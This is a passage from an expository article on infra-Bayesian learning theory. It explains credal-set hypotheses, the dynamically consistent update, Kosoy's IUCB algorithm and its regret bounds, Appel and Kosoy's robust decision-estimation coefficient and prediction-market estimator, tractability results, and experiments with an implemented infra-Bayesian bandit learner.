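A class can be unlearnable even without traps if testing a hypothesis takes a fixed share of the agent's horizon $N$. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 0.5 per pull, and arm B either always gives 0 or gives 0 for the first $N/4$ pulls and 1 from then on. Testing B loses $N/8$ in total reward if B always gives 0, while ignoring B loses $N/4$ if it eventually gives 1. Averaged over the $N$ rounds, both losses stay constant as $N$ grows. For this reason, *Performance guarantees* rules out hypotheses that refer to the agent's horizon.

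Even in a learnable class, finding the prior-optimal policy is usually computationally intractable. This is one reason to study simpler algorithms such as IUCB, an infra-Bayesian relative of UCB that is optimistic across hypotheses.

### Keeping to a plan

So far the agent has ranked complete policies before seeing any observations. If it chooses actions along the way, it needs an update rule, and applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately can make it abandon a good plan. In the earlier example with a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias, the agent planned to take a bet that pays 1 if the fair coin shows heads, but switched to a sure 0.4 once it learned whether the coins matched.

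Kosoy explains that a plan which is best in the worst case often hedges between different possible observations. Updating each distribution separately discards the branches that didn't happen, and with them the reason for the hedge. The infra-Bayesian update keeps a summary of those branches. Each distribution becomes a pair $(m, b)$, where $m$ is a set of weights on histories that may add up to less than 1, and the offset $b$ is a constant added to the expected reward. When the agent observes an event $L$, the pair changes as follows:

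$$(m,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\mathbf{1}_L\, m,\ \ b + m[(1-\mathbf{1}_L)\,g]\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_L$ is 1 for histories consistent with the observation and 0 for the rest, and $g$ is the reward that the agent's plan earns in each history. The square brackets denote a sum over histories weighted by $m$. The update removes the histories that the observation rules out, but adds the reward the plan would have earned in them to the offset.

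Suppose the agent hears that the coins match. A match has probability 0.5 whatever the second coin's bias, so taking the sure payment now adds $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ to the offset.

| Second coin | Offset from the other report | Total if it bets now | Total if it takes 0.4 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Always heads | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Worst case | – | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If the second coin always lands tails, a match means the fair coin shows tails and the bet fails. But the same bet would have succeeded after the other report, which is why the offset is 0.5. Betting is worth 0.5 whatever the second coin's bias, so the agent keeps to its plan.

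The weights in $m$ have to stay below 1 so that the agent remembers how well each distribution predicted the observation. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, the second should now matter much less. Without an offset, though, its small weights would make its total reward look like the worst case. If the plan would have earned 0.6 in the other branches, the offsets are 0.30 and 0.594. The first distribution then determines the worst case for any plan that earns less than 0.6 in the current branch under both distributions.

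After the update, the agent rescales all the values in the same way, which doesn't change their order. Without ambiguity, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. In the ten-round problem, if the first pull shows that B is bad, the hypothesis that B is good adds the same constant to the value of every remaining plan. It therefore doesn't affect the comparison between plans, and the agent switches to A.

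To be consistent in this way, the agent has to keep track of the rewards it would have received in situations that never arose, and its updated beliefs have to depend on its rewards and plans as well as on the evidence. One could also object that an agent has no reason to care about the other report once it knows the coins match. A defender can reply that regret is measured from the start, so a learner designed to keep regret low should follow its initial ranking. This is a good reason for a designer to use the rule, but it is less persuasive if the agent has since found that its original hypotheses were poor.

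### Assuming the worst only of what cannot be learned

Planning for the worst can seem absurd. Anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but people don't plan as if they will. Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that the agent assumes the worst only about things it can't learn. It can have a hypothesis that puts a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and once it has learned that the limit holds, it can plan on a stroke being unlikely.

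The agent can still rank its policies when one of its hypotheses is hopeless. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.05 to a hypothesis under which a disaster may wipe out all its rewards, whatever it does. Every policy's value is then 95 per cent of what it would be under the other hypotheses alone, so the ranking stays the same. If the agent instead merged this hypothesis with the others in a union, every policy would have a value of 0 and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them.

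The agent can also benefit from a precise hypothesis while still giving weight to a vaguer one. Suppose arm A gives 0.75. An agent that counts on only 0.7 from B will stay with A, however good B's record is. If it also has a hypothesis under which B's mean is always 0.8, it can pull B and return to A if B's average falls clearly below 0.75. Over a long horizon, this strategy loses almost nothing under the vague hypothesis and gains nearly 0.05 per round under the precise one. By the regret argument, any positive weight on the precise hypothesis is eventually enough to make the agent use B.

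But the agent can only do this if someone has given it the precise hypothesis. Whether something counts as unlearnable depends on how the designer sets up the hypotheses as well as on the world. In the ten-round problem, one pull of B is enough to reveal its kind, but the agent that uses the union never pulls B. The mathematics permits both the mixture and the union, and doesn't determine which uncertainties should get prior weights. In one of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, an agent with ambiguous reward ranges never switches arms, even if the other arm consistently gives higher rewards.

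Prior weights can also mislead the agent. *Performance guarantees* describes an agent that keeps receiving messages in Morse code, which promise a large reward if it continues with an action that loses it reward until a certain date. The date passes without the promised reward, and a new message arrives with an apology and a later date. If the prior favours hypotheses under which at least one of these promises is true, and no other hypothesis makes the messages likely, the agent may keep complying for a large part of its life. This can happen to both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents. A prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent it, but there is no proof that it would.

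### When the world is better than expected

An infra-Bayesian agent can go wrong in an unusual way when its circumstances are better than its hypotheses lead it to expect. *Performance guarantees* illustrates this with an agent that should learn not to touch a hot stove. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a sunny day is worth 3, a rainy day is worth 0, and touching the stove subtracts 1. The weather doesn't depend on what the agent does.

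Suppose the agent's policy is to touch the stove every day for as long as sun and rain alternate. If its hypothesis allows any weather, the worst case is constant rain, which gives an average of 0. If the weather alternates, the agent burns its hand every day but still earns an average of 0.5. This is better than the worst case, so the policy has no regret under this hypothesis, despite the daily burns.

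An ordinary Bayesian learner that considers only bandits can have the same fault for a different reason, because it assigns extremely low probability to a long alternating pattern. In both cases, low regret on the agent's own hypotheses does not limit how badly the agent behaves in a world they don't describe.

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses have an advantage here because an incomplete description can be enough. Suppose it rains on exactly those days whose number is not divisible by any square above 1, such as 4, 9 or 25. The agent has no hypothesis for the full pattern, but it has one under which days divisible by 4 or 9 are always sunny and the weather on other days is unconstrained. Under this partial hypothesis, a sensible agent gets an average reward of 1.0 per day in the worst case, while an agent that touches the stove whenever the weather has followed the full pattern could get only about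 0.18. The second agent's regret is about 0.82 per day, so a policy that has learned the partial hypothesis can't have this fault.

It is an open question how many partial descriptions an agent would need in a realistic world. One proposal adds hypotheses that limit how bad everything else can be on average, so that ordinary good luck would no longer be surprising. *Performance guarantees* points out that the period for the average is hard to choose. Limits over fixed periods can all fail if the runs of bad days keep getting longer. A limit over the agent's whole lifetime would have to refer to its horizon, which can make the class unlearnable.

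## Optimism across hypotheses, worst case within each

An agent that chooses by worst case can also explore without a prior. It values each arm at its worst case within each hypothesis, as before, but then acts on the most favourable hypothesis that the data have not ruled out instead of averaging over hypotheses. Kosoy develops this rule for bandits in which every arm has an unknown credal set over outcomes. In each round, nature may pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set, and its pick can depend on everything that has happened so far, including the arm just chosen.

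### Regret against the maximin value

Under a hypothesis $M$, each arm $a$ has a guaranteed expected reward $f_M(a)$, and the highest of these guarantees is the maximin value $V_M$:

$$f_M(a)=\min_{p\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(a,x)],\qquad V_M=\max_a f_M(a).$$

Regret over $n$ rounds against the maximin value is $nV_M$ minus the agent's expected total reward when nature uses the worst strategy $\theta$ that $M$ allows ($\theta\models M$ means that $M$ allows $\theta$).

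In the ten-round problem, $V_M$ is 0.7 if B is good and 0.5 if B is bad.

| Policy | Regret if B is good | Regret if B is bad | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Always B | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Try B once | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Always pulling A had a maximum regret of 4.0 when the benchmark was the better arm's actual reward. Here the maximum is 2.0, because a good B guarantees only 0.7 and missing the extra 0.2 it might yield doesn't count as regret. Exploring still has a much lower maximum regret. Over $n$ rounds, always pulling A risks a regret of $0.2n$, while trying B once risks 0.4 regardless of $n$.

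### The IUCB algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm is called IUCB, for "imprecise UCB". It keeps a confidence set of hypotheses and works in cycles:

1. Pick the hypothesis in the set with the highest maximin value.
2. Play that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly and keep the average of the outcomes.
3. Stop when the average is informative enough to shrink the set substantially.
4. Remove the hypotheses that fit the average poorly, and start again.

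In the ten-round problem, the agent starts with the hypothesis that B is good, since 0.7 is more than 0.5, and pulls B. If B turns out to be bad, the agent rules out that hypothesis and pulls A from then on.

If A paid 0.8, a fully optimistic agent could stay with a good B that paid only 0.7. IUCB values a good B at 0.7, so it pulls A instead. Optimism helps a learner only where evidence can correct it, and a learner can use evidence to rule out a wrong hypothesis but not to predict what nature will choose next.

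The proof that IUCB works rests on one inequality. Let $\hat M$ be the hypothesis the agent has picked, $\hat a$ its best arm and $\bar y$ the average outcome so far in the cycle. With high probability the true hypothesis $M$ is still in the confidence set, so $V_{\hat M}$ is at least $V_M$. If the reward doesn't change too sharply with the outcome, then

$$\text{average reward}\;\ge\;V_{\hat M}-\text{dist}\big(\bar y,\,K_{\hat M}(\hat a)\big)\;\ge\;V_M-\text{dist}\big(\bar y,\,K_{\hat M}(\hat a)\big),$$

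where $K_{\hat M}(\hat a)$ is the set of expected outcomes that $\hat M$ allows for the arm. If the average outcome lies in this set, the agent has earned at least the true maximin value. If the average is well outside the set, the agent may have earned less, but it now has evidence against $\hat M$.

An agent can go on forever without rejecting a false hypothesis if the environment keeps behaving as though it were true. This does no harm, since the agent then receives at least the worst-case reward under that hypothesis.

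### Hypotheses made of linear equations

With infinitely many arms, the agent can't learn about each one separately, so the hypotheses have to connect them. Kosoy's traffic-light example shows how. Two roads lead from a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. A hypothesis consists of two unknown totals:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{beach trips}+\text{cinema trips}]=\theta_1,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{trips on the crossing road}]=\theta_2.$$

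The program chooses how long each light stays red, and its reward is minus the total time drivers spend waiting. For illustration, suppose every light has a 60-second cycle. A driver on a road with $r$ seconds of red meets a red light with probability $r/60$ and then waits $r/2$ seconds on average, so the mean wait is $r^2/120$ seconds. With 1,000 leisure trips a day and 250 trips on the crossing road, the total waiting times in seconds are as follows.

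| Red for beach road | Red for cinema road | All go to the beach | All go to the cinema | 90% go to the beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 30 s | 11,250 | 11,250 | 11,250 |
| 20 s | 20 s | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 13 s | 43 s | 6,612 | 20,612 | 8,012 |

A program that knows the two totals but not the split does best in the worst case with 20 seconds on both roads.

An ordinary bandit model doesn't fit this problem because the split changes from day to day. Methods for adversarial bandits with infinitely many arms don't fit either, because they require the reward to vary regularly with the arm, and residents might abruptly change their habits when a red light passes a certain length. Kosoy requires only that the credal set vary regularly with the arm.

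Kosoy's theorems assume that each hypothesis constrains only the expected outcome, through equations that are linear in the outcome for a fixed hypothesis and linear in the hypothesis's parameters for a fixed outcome. The reward must also be a convex function of the outcome, though she describes a partial way around this requirement.

Many kinds of partial knowledge take this form. In another of her examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medication each month. The probability of one symptom depends on the treatment and on an unknown trait of the patient, while a second symptom is unpredictable. The probability of a third symptom given the first two is again learnable. Saying that a conditional probability equals $\theta$ amounts to the linear equation $P(\text{both})=\theta\,P(\text{first})$, so the doctor's hypotheses take this form even though they don't constrain the second symptom at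 all.

The ten-round problem also qualifies, because pulling B reveals its kind as well as a reward. "B is good" then becomes the equation "a pull shows the good kind with probability 1", and nature can still choose any reward within the range.

### Where the square root comes from

IUCB ends a cycle of $\tau$ rounds when some hypothesis in the set is at least $2(d+1)\eta/\sqrt{\tau}$ away from fitting the average outcome, where $d$ is the dimension of the parameter space and $\eta$ is a constant that allows for noise. The agent then removes every hypothesis more than $\eta/\sqrt{\tau}$ away. This makes the set at least $2(d+1)$ times narrower in one direction, which removes at least $1/e^2$ (about 14 per cent) of its volume. After roughly $d^2$ cycles, ignoring logarithms, the set is too thin in every direction for its remaining hypotheses to cause much regret.

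Until a cycle ends, every hypothesis in the set nearly fits the average, including the one the agent is acting on. The regret in the cycle is therefore of the order of $d\eta\sqrt{\tau}$. Adding this up over $d^2$ cycles that share $n$ rounds gives at most about $d^2\eta\sqrt n$, since the sum of the square roots is largest when the cycles are equally long. The full bound, without logarithms and lower-order terms, is

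$$R_n\lesssim\frac{\rho\,d^2\,w^{5/6}}{\sigma}\sqrt n,$$

where $w$ is the number of equations in a hypothesis. The number of arms doesn't appear, because IUCB only ever plays arms that are best under some hypothesis.

The other two quantities describe the geometry of the problem. The "sine" $\sigma$ measures the angle at which the solutions of a hypothesis's equations meet the boundary of the possible outcomes. If this angle is small, an average outcome can almost satisfy the equations and still be far from any outcome the hypothesis allows. The parameter $\rho$ measures how much a small change in the outcome can affect a hypothesis's fit. Both are harmless in many natural cases. For outcomes that unfold in $m$ steps with some conditional probabilities fixed, as in the medical example, $\sigma$ is 1 and $\rho$ is at most $4m$.

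The constants in Kosoy's explicit bound are large. With two possible outcomes, $d=2$, $\rho=2$, $\sigma=1$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound for a million rounds is about 19 million, although regret cannot exceed 2 million. The bound stays above the maximum possible regret until well after 100 million rounds. It establishes the rate of growth, and IUCB may do much better in practice.

### A faster rate when the arms are well separated

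Regret grows only logarithmically if there is a positive gap $g$ between hypotheses:

$$R_n\lesssim\frac{\rho^2\,d^4\,w^{5/3}}{\sigma^2\,g}\ln n.$$

Suppose optimism leads the agent to act on a false hypothesis whose guaranteed reward is at least as high as that of the true one, but the arm that is best under the false hypothesis actually has a lower guarantee than the best arm available. The expected outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for this arm must then differ by at least the gap $g$. Once the confidence set is narrower than $g$, any hypothesis the agent picks leads it to an arm that is actually best, so it stops losing reward.

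A simpler sufficient condition is that every inferior arm's highest possible expected reward is at least $g$ below the best arm's guarantee. In the ten-round problem $g$ is 0.2, because A's expected reward is 0.5, a good B guarantees 0.7, and a bad B yields at most 0.3. This condition is more demanding than requiring a gap in an ordinary bandit, where the gap is between two fixed means. If a good B could average anything from 0.4 to 0.9, the condition would fail, because B could be either better or worse than A.

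Kosoy applies the result to repeated two-player zero-sum games in which the agent doesn't know the payoffs. If the possible payoff tables are sufficiently distinct, the agent's regret is logarithmic. Earlier methods for such games had square-root regret bounds.

### When the feedback is too thin

Some dependence on $d$, $\sigma$ and $\rho$ is unavoidable. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case of Kosoy's setting, so by their known lower bound, regret is at least of order $d\sqrt n$ for some problems. Kosoy also constructs a problem with only two parameters in which regret grows linearly in $n$ when $\rho$ is very large.

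Her result about $\sigma$ explains why the theory uses equations rather than inequalities. In one example, nature's outcome is a point in a ball of radius 1 in $D$ dimensions, each arm is a direction, and the reward is how far the point lies in that direction. Each hypothesis is an inequality that bars nature from one cap of the ball. The best arm points directly away from the missing cap and guarantees −0.5. Any arm at least 60 degrees from the best one guarantees only −1, because nature can still choose the point directly opposite that arm. When the agent tries such an arm and receives −1, it learns little more than that the best arm isn't within 60 degrees, which in high dimensions eliminates only a tiny share of the possible directions.

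Kosoy proves the lower bound for equations that come closer and closer to these inequalities, so that $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero. Average regret over the hypotheses is then at least of the order of

$$n^{(D-3)/(D-1)}.$$

The exponent is 1/3 in four dimensions, 7/9 in ten and about 0.96 in fifty, so no fixed power of $n$ below 1 can cover all dimensions, even though a hypothesis has only about $D$ parameters.

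For the same reason, reward alone is often too little feedback. If the outcome is a single number, a linear equation either fixes its mean, as in an ordinary bandit, or doesn't limit it at all. A hypothesis such as "this arm's mean reward is at least 0.7" needs an inequality. Kosoy reports that simple bandits with hypotheses of this kind often have poor regret bounds, though she doesn't spell out the argument. One way around this is to include the reward's square and higher powers in the outcome, so that a hypothesis can relate the mean to the spread without fixing either.

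The difficulty arises only when there are very many arms. With $k$ arms, an algorithm for adversarial bandits keeps regret against the best fixed arm to the order of $\sqrt{kn}$ over $n$ rounds, using only the rewards. The best fixed arm earns at least the maximin value, so regret against that value is no larger. An agent therefore needs credal-set hypotheses to learn when it has a continuous range of traffic-light settings, but not when it has only two arms.

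### Measuring whether a hypothesis still fits

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory beyond linear equations. In their framework, an "action" can be a complete policy for a multi-step episode, and its outcome is everything that happens in that episode. In each round, their agent makes a prediction for every action and compares each prediction with its hypotheses.

The comparison has to be one-sided. If the agent predicts that an action will succeed with probability 0.8, this is consistent with a hypothesis that allows anything from 0.7 to 0.9. The hypothesis is vaguer than the prediction, but that doesn't make it wrong. Appel and Kosoy therefore define the distance from one credal set to another as

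$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\,\min_{\nu\in\Phi}D(\mu,\nu).$$

The distance from $\Psi$ to $\Phi$ is zero whenever $\Psi$ lies inside $\Phi$. For example, if $D$ is the difference in probability, the distance from the range 0.75–0.85 to the range 0.7–0.9 is 0, while the distance in the other direction is 0.05. For $D$ they use the Hellinger distance, whose square for a finite list of outcomes is $\tfrac12\sum_x(\sqrt{\mu(x)}-\sqrt{\nu(x)})^2$. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

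### Regret that information cannot prevent

Dylan Foster and co-authors introduced the decision-estimation coefficient in 2021 to measure how hard an ordinary learning problem is. Given a prediction, it asks how much regret the agent risks from hypotheses that its own choice of actions would hardly distinguish from that prediction. Appel and Kosoy's robust version for a prediction $\bar M$ is

$$\text{dec}_\varepsilon(\bar M)=\min_{p}\max_{\mu}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\mu,p}\big[V_M-f_{\bar M}(a)\big]\;:\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu,p}\big[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

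The agent chooses the probabilities $p$ of its actions, and an adversary chooses weights $\mu$ on the hypotheses that add up to at most 1. A hypothesis that fits the prediction can have a weight of 1, while one whose squared distance from the prediction is twice the limit can have at most 1/2. Each prediction has its own coefficient, and the coefficient for the whole problem is the one for the worst prediction.

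Suppose the agent in the two-arm problem predicts that B is bad and pays 0.2, and it pulls B with probability $p$. If the prediction is right, the agent loses $0.3p$ by not always pulling A. If B is really good, it loses a further 0.2 compared with the 0.7 it could have had. A pull of B would distinguish the two cases completely, so the hypothesis that B is good can have a weight of at most $\varepsilon^2/p$. As long as that weight is below 1, the agent minimises

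$$0.3\,p+0.2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{p}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the best choice is to pull B about 8 per cent of the time, and the coefficient for this prediction is about 0.049. Pulling B more often loses too much reward if the prediction is right, and pulling it less often makes the good hypothesis too hard to detect.

Foster and co-authors also introduced an algorithm called Estimations to Decisions (E2D), which Appel and Kosoy adapt to credal sets. Their version repeats this calculation in every round. An estimator supplies a prediction, the agent draws an action from the best probabilities $p$, and the outcome goes back to the estimator. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose squared distances from the predictions add up to more than a limit $\beta$. With $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/n}$, its regret under every hypothesis satisfies

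$$R_n\le 2n\,\text{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2n\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of error. The term $\alpha$ limits the estimator's optimism, meaning how far its predicted rewards may exceed the true expected rewards in total.

In ordinary learning problems, accurate predictions can't be very optimistic, so $\alpha$ would be unnecessary, but with credal sets, a prediction can count as accurate and still be very optimistic. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is always 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so its distance is zero in every round. If another arm guarantees 0.85, the agent may stay with the first arm and lose 0.05 per round without any sign of error.

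### An estimator built like a prediction market

To keep both kinds of error small, Appel and Kosoy design an estimator that simulates a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some initial wealth. The market's odds are the agent's prediction, and bettors who disagree with them place bets. The estimator sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens.

If a hypothesis is true and the predictions keep violating it, its bettor makes a steady profit. But no bettor can end up with more than all the wealth in the market, so the predictions can't violate a true hypothesis for long. For a finite number of hypotheses $|\mathcal H|$, this gives

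$$\beta\le\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}.$$

With 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta=0.01$, the squared errors add up to at most about 12, however many rounds there are.

Another bettor is a pessimist who always bets that rewards will be lower than predicted. In each round, the algorithm multiplies this bettor's wealth by

$$1+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{n}}\,\big(\text{predicted reward}-\text{received reward}\big).$$

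In a run of 10,000 rounds, if the estimator kept predicting 0.9 for an arm whose reward was always 0.8, the pessimist's wealth would double in about 830 rounds. The pessimist starts with almost half of the total wealth, so the odds have to change before then. This limits $\alpha$ to the order of $\sqrt n$.

If there are infinitely many hypotheses, the estimator uses a finite selection of them and slightly enlarges each credal set to cover nearby hypotheses. An ordinary learner can't enlarge its hypotheses, because each one assigns a single distribution to each action.

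### What can be learned, and how fast

Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some algorithm keeps its largest regret below a constant multiple of $n^c$ for some $c<1$. The coefficient nearly determines which problems are learnable. E2D learns the problem if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$ and the estimator's errors grow no faster than $n^b$ for some $b<1$. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can learn the problem.

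The exact rate is less certain. Ignoring estimation errors and logarithms, their bounds compare as follows.

| How the coefficient shrinks | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $n^{1/2}$ | The result doesn't apply |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $n^{3/4}$ | $n^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $n^{5/6}$ | $n^{3/4}$ |

For linear credal-set bandits, E2D improves the bound's dependence on the dimension from IUCB's $d^2$ to $d$, which is the best possible for ordinary linear bandits. With ten parameters, this makes the bound about ten times smaller. Both bounds still depend on $\sigma$ and $\rho$.

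Appel and Kosoy also apply E2D to robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action has a credal set of next states and rewards. A robot that works among people could use such a model, with precise probabilities for its own movements and sets of probabilities for what people do. For $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, E2D's regret is of the order of

$$H\sqrt{S^3AN},\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad H^2(SA)^{1/3}N^{2/3}$$

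for the earlier algorithm by Tian and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from how the two papers scale rewards, which accounts for one factor of $H$. After correcting for this, and without constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only if $N$ exceeds $S^7A$. With ten states and five actions, that is 50 million episodes. The improvement in the growth rate is real, but the earlier bound is better for any moderately large problem that doesn't run for an extremely long time.

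The proof replaces each robust Markov decision process with a much vaguer hypothesis. For every state and step, this substitute specifies a recommended action and a lower bound on the expected sum of that action's reward and a value assigned to the next state. It allows anything to happen after the other actions. An agent with low regret under every such substitute also has low regret under the original hypotheses, so it never needs to learn a full model of nature's options.

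### Doing better when nature is harmless

An agent that prepares for the worst case might seem bound to earn only its worst-case reward. But several hypotheses can be true of the same environment, and the agent's regret has to be low under all of them. If $\theta$ is what nature actually does, then for a learner with low regret

$$\text{average reward}\;\gtrsim\;\max_{M:\,\theta\,\models\,M}V_M.$$

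The agent therefore does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

Suppose the traffic program also has hypotheses under which a fixed share of residents goes to the beach. If 90 per cent always go there, two hypotheses are true, one that fixes only the totals and one that also fixes the split. The first guarantees a total wait of at most 10,000 seconds a day. The second guarantees about 8,000 with the lights at 13 and 43 seconds, so a program with low regret under both must eventually reduce its daily average to about 8,000. If residents respond to the new lights by going to the cinema, the fixed split is no longer true. The program can then rely only on the totals, and its long-run average should be at most about 10,000.

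More hypotheses also mean more to learn. In the market estimator, doubling the number of hypotheses raises the limit on the squared errors by only $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. However, the new hypotheses may also raise the decision-estimation coefficient, and the logarithmic limit on the errors doesn't restrict that increase.

### How much computation this takes

All these bounds count rounds of experience, not the computing time between them. IUCB has to search a set of hypotheses for the one with the highest maximin value, which requires optimising over worst cases. E2D solves a similar problem in every round. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve square-root regret in robust Markov decision processes.

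Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the first positive answer for a class of linear credal-set bandits. They assume the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear in both, and every hypothesis consists of linear equations connecting the arm to the expected outcome. The traffic-light example falls outside this class because its reward isn't linear in the light settings.

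Their learner doesn't search through hypotheses. It keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and outcome it has found to be possible, and gives each arm the score

$$U(a)=\min_y\big[r(a,y)+\lambda\,p(a,y)\big].$$

The penalty $p(a,y)$ is large for combinations far outside what the learner has seen. An untried arm therefore gets a high score, because the learner has no evidence yet that nature can do much damage there. The learner plays the arm with the highest score until the penalty of its average outcome, multiplied by the number of rounds in the current block, reaches 1. A more surprising average therefore ends the block sooner, after ten rounds if the penalty is 0.1 and after a thousand if it is 0.001.

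At the end of a block, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to take in the new outcome, which lowers the scores of arms that could lead to similar results. Only about $\ln n$ blocks are possible. Each adds regret of the order of $\lambda$, and there is a further loss of about $1/\lambda$ per round. Setting $\lambda=\sqrt n$ keeps the total to about $\sqrt n$, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. (Kosoy and Pathak credit the language model GPT-6 Astra with improving their own bound of $n^{2/3}$ to this rate.)

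Small changes to the assumptions make the problem NP-hard. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with the set of probability distributions over a finite list, which is the natural choice for something like a patient's symptoms. Others are to let the arms form a general polytope or to allow slightly more complicated equations. In each case, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the best arm unless P = NP. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is computationally easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

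Other recent work extends credal-set ideas beyond bandits. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) studies prediction with hypotheses that allow several labels for the same input. Efficient learning in Appel and Kosoy's broader framework is still an open question.

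## What an implemented infra-Bayesian agent does

Most results on credal-set hypotheses are theorems about agents that nobody has built. Aryal and colleagues wrote what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems that have finitely many possible outcomes and are stateless, meaning that a choice doesn't affect what is available later.

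### Beliefs as a list of evaluators

A credal set usually contains infinitely many distributions, so a program can't list them all. The implementation stores a finite list of "evaluators" instead. Each evaluator combines a probability distribution $\mu$ with a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and assigns a reward function $f$ the value

$$a(f) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b.$$

The agent's lower expectation of $f$ is the smallest of these values. The infra-Bayesian update uses the scale and offset to keep the agent to its plan.

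A short list of evaluators is enough because the worst case always lies at a corner of the set. If an arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent needs only the evaluators for 0.3 and 0.7, since any probability in between gives a value between theirs. The update is linear, so it moves the corners without creating new ones.

In each round the agent considers a grid of policies, each a set of probabilities for pulling the arms. It computes every policy's lower expectation and picks the policy with the highest. It then draws an arm from that policy and updates the evaluators when it sees the outcome.

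A single evaluator can also learn by Bayes' rule, because its distribution can be a weighted average over several possible success rates. For example, if it starts with equal weights on 0.3 and 0.7, three rewards in four pulls raise the weight on 0.7 to about 84 per cent.

An agent with only one evaluator has nothing to minimise over, so it should behave exactly like a Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four two-armed bandits. They gave both agents the same grid of success rates and the same random seeds, and the regret curves coincided. This tests the code but doesn't show whether worst-case choice is useful.

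Their experiment with Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on the worst case either. An agent can take a closed box, or take it together with an open box that holds 1 dollar. The closed box holds 10 dollars if a predictor expected the agent to leave the open box, and nothing otherwise. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability $p$, and the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, the expected reward is

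$$(20\alpha - 11)\,p + 11 - 10\alpha.$$

Leaving the open box is therefore best whenever $\alpha$ exceeds 0.55, and the agent chose the best policy on both sides of that threshold. An agent that treats the contents as fixed always takes both boxes, so it earns 1 dollar instead of 10 against a perfect predictor. The infra-Bayesian agent does better because it ranks policies and knows how the prediction depends on them. It knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn and faces no ambiguity that would call for pessimism.

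### Two arms with ambiguous rewards

Ambiguity matters in the next experiment. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change in every round, and the agent has no information about how. Its lower expectations for the two arms are 0.3 and 0.4, so it always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4.

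The agent stays with arm 2 even if arm 1 keeps giving higher rewards. Aryal and colleagues argue that this is correct because whatever controls the rewards might make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent switches. Their argument holds if nothing connects past rewards to future ones. But if the arms have fixed average rewards of 0.7 and 0.4, the agent misses out on an average of 0.3 per round, or 300 over 1,000 rounds.

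The paper's title claims that infra-Bayesian agents outperform classical ones in worst-case robustness. In this experiment, the classical agents are Bayesians who are each certain of one corner of the two arms' reward-rate ranges. Only one of the four corners leads to a different choice from the infra-Bayesian agent's, which is arm 2. A Bayesian who is certain that arm 1's reward rate is 0.7 and arm 2's is 0.4 pulls arm 1, and loses 0.5 per round if the true rates are 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent never loses more than 0.3 per round. A Bayesian at any other corner also pulls arm 2, and so does one with a uniform prior over the ranges, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison shows that a confident, mistaken prior can lead to greater losses, which is a much narrower claim than the title's.

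The infra-Bayesian agent also does not minimise worst-case regret. An agent that pulled arm 1 with probability 3/8 would have an expected regret of at most 0.19 per round. The infra-Bayesian agent evaluates such policies but does not choose them, because it maximises guaranteed reward and any chance of pulling arm 1 lowers the guarantee.

Aryal and colleagues also note that their regret bounds are still linear. This is consistent with the bounds of Kosoy and Appel, which grow more slowly than the number of rounds but measure regret against the maximin value. By that standard, always pulling arm 2 has no regret, so the experiment doesn't test those bounds. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes the general guarantees that can currently be proved for infra-Bayesian agents as "pretty weak".

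### The trap bandit

The third bandit experiment is more informative because it combines uncertainty about the arms with the risk of a large loss. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is also either safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm occasionally pays −1,000.

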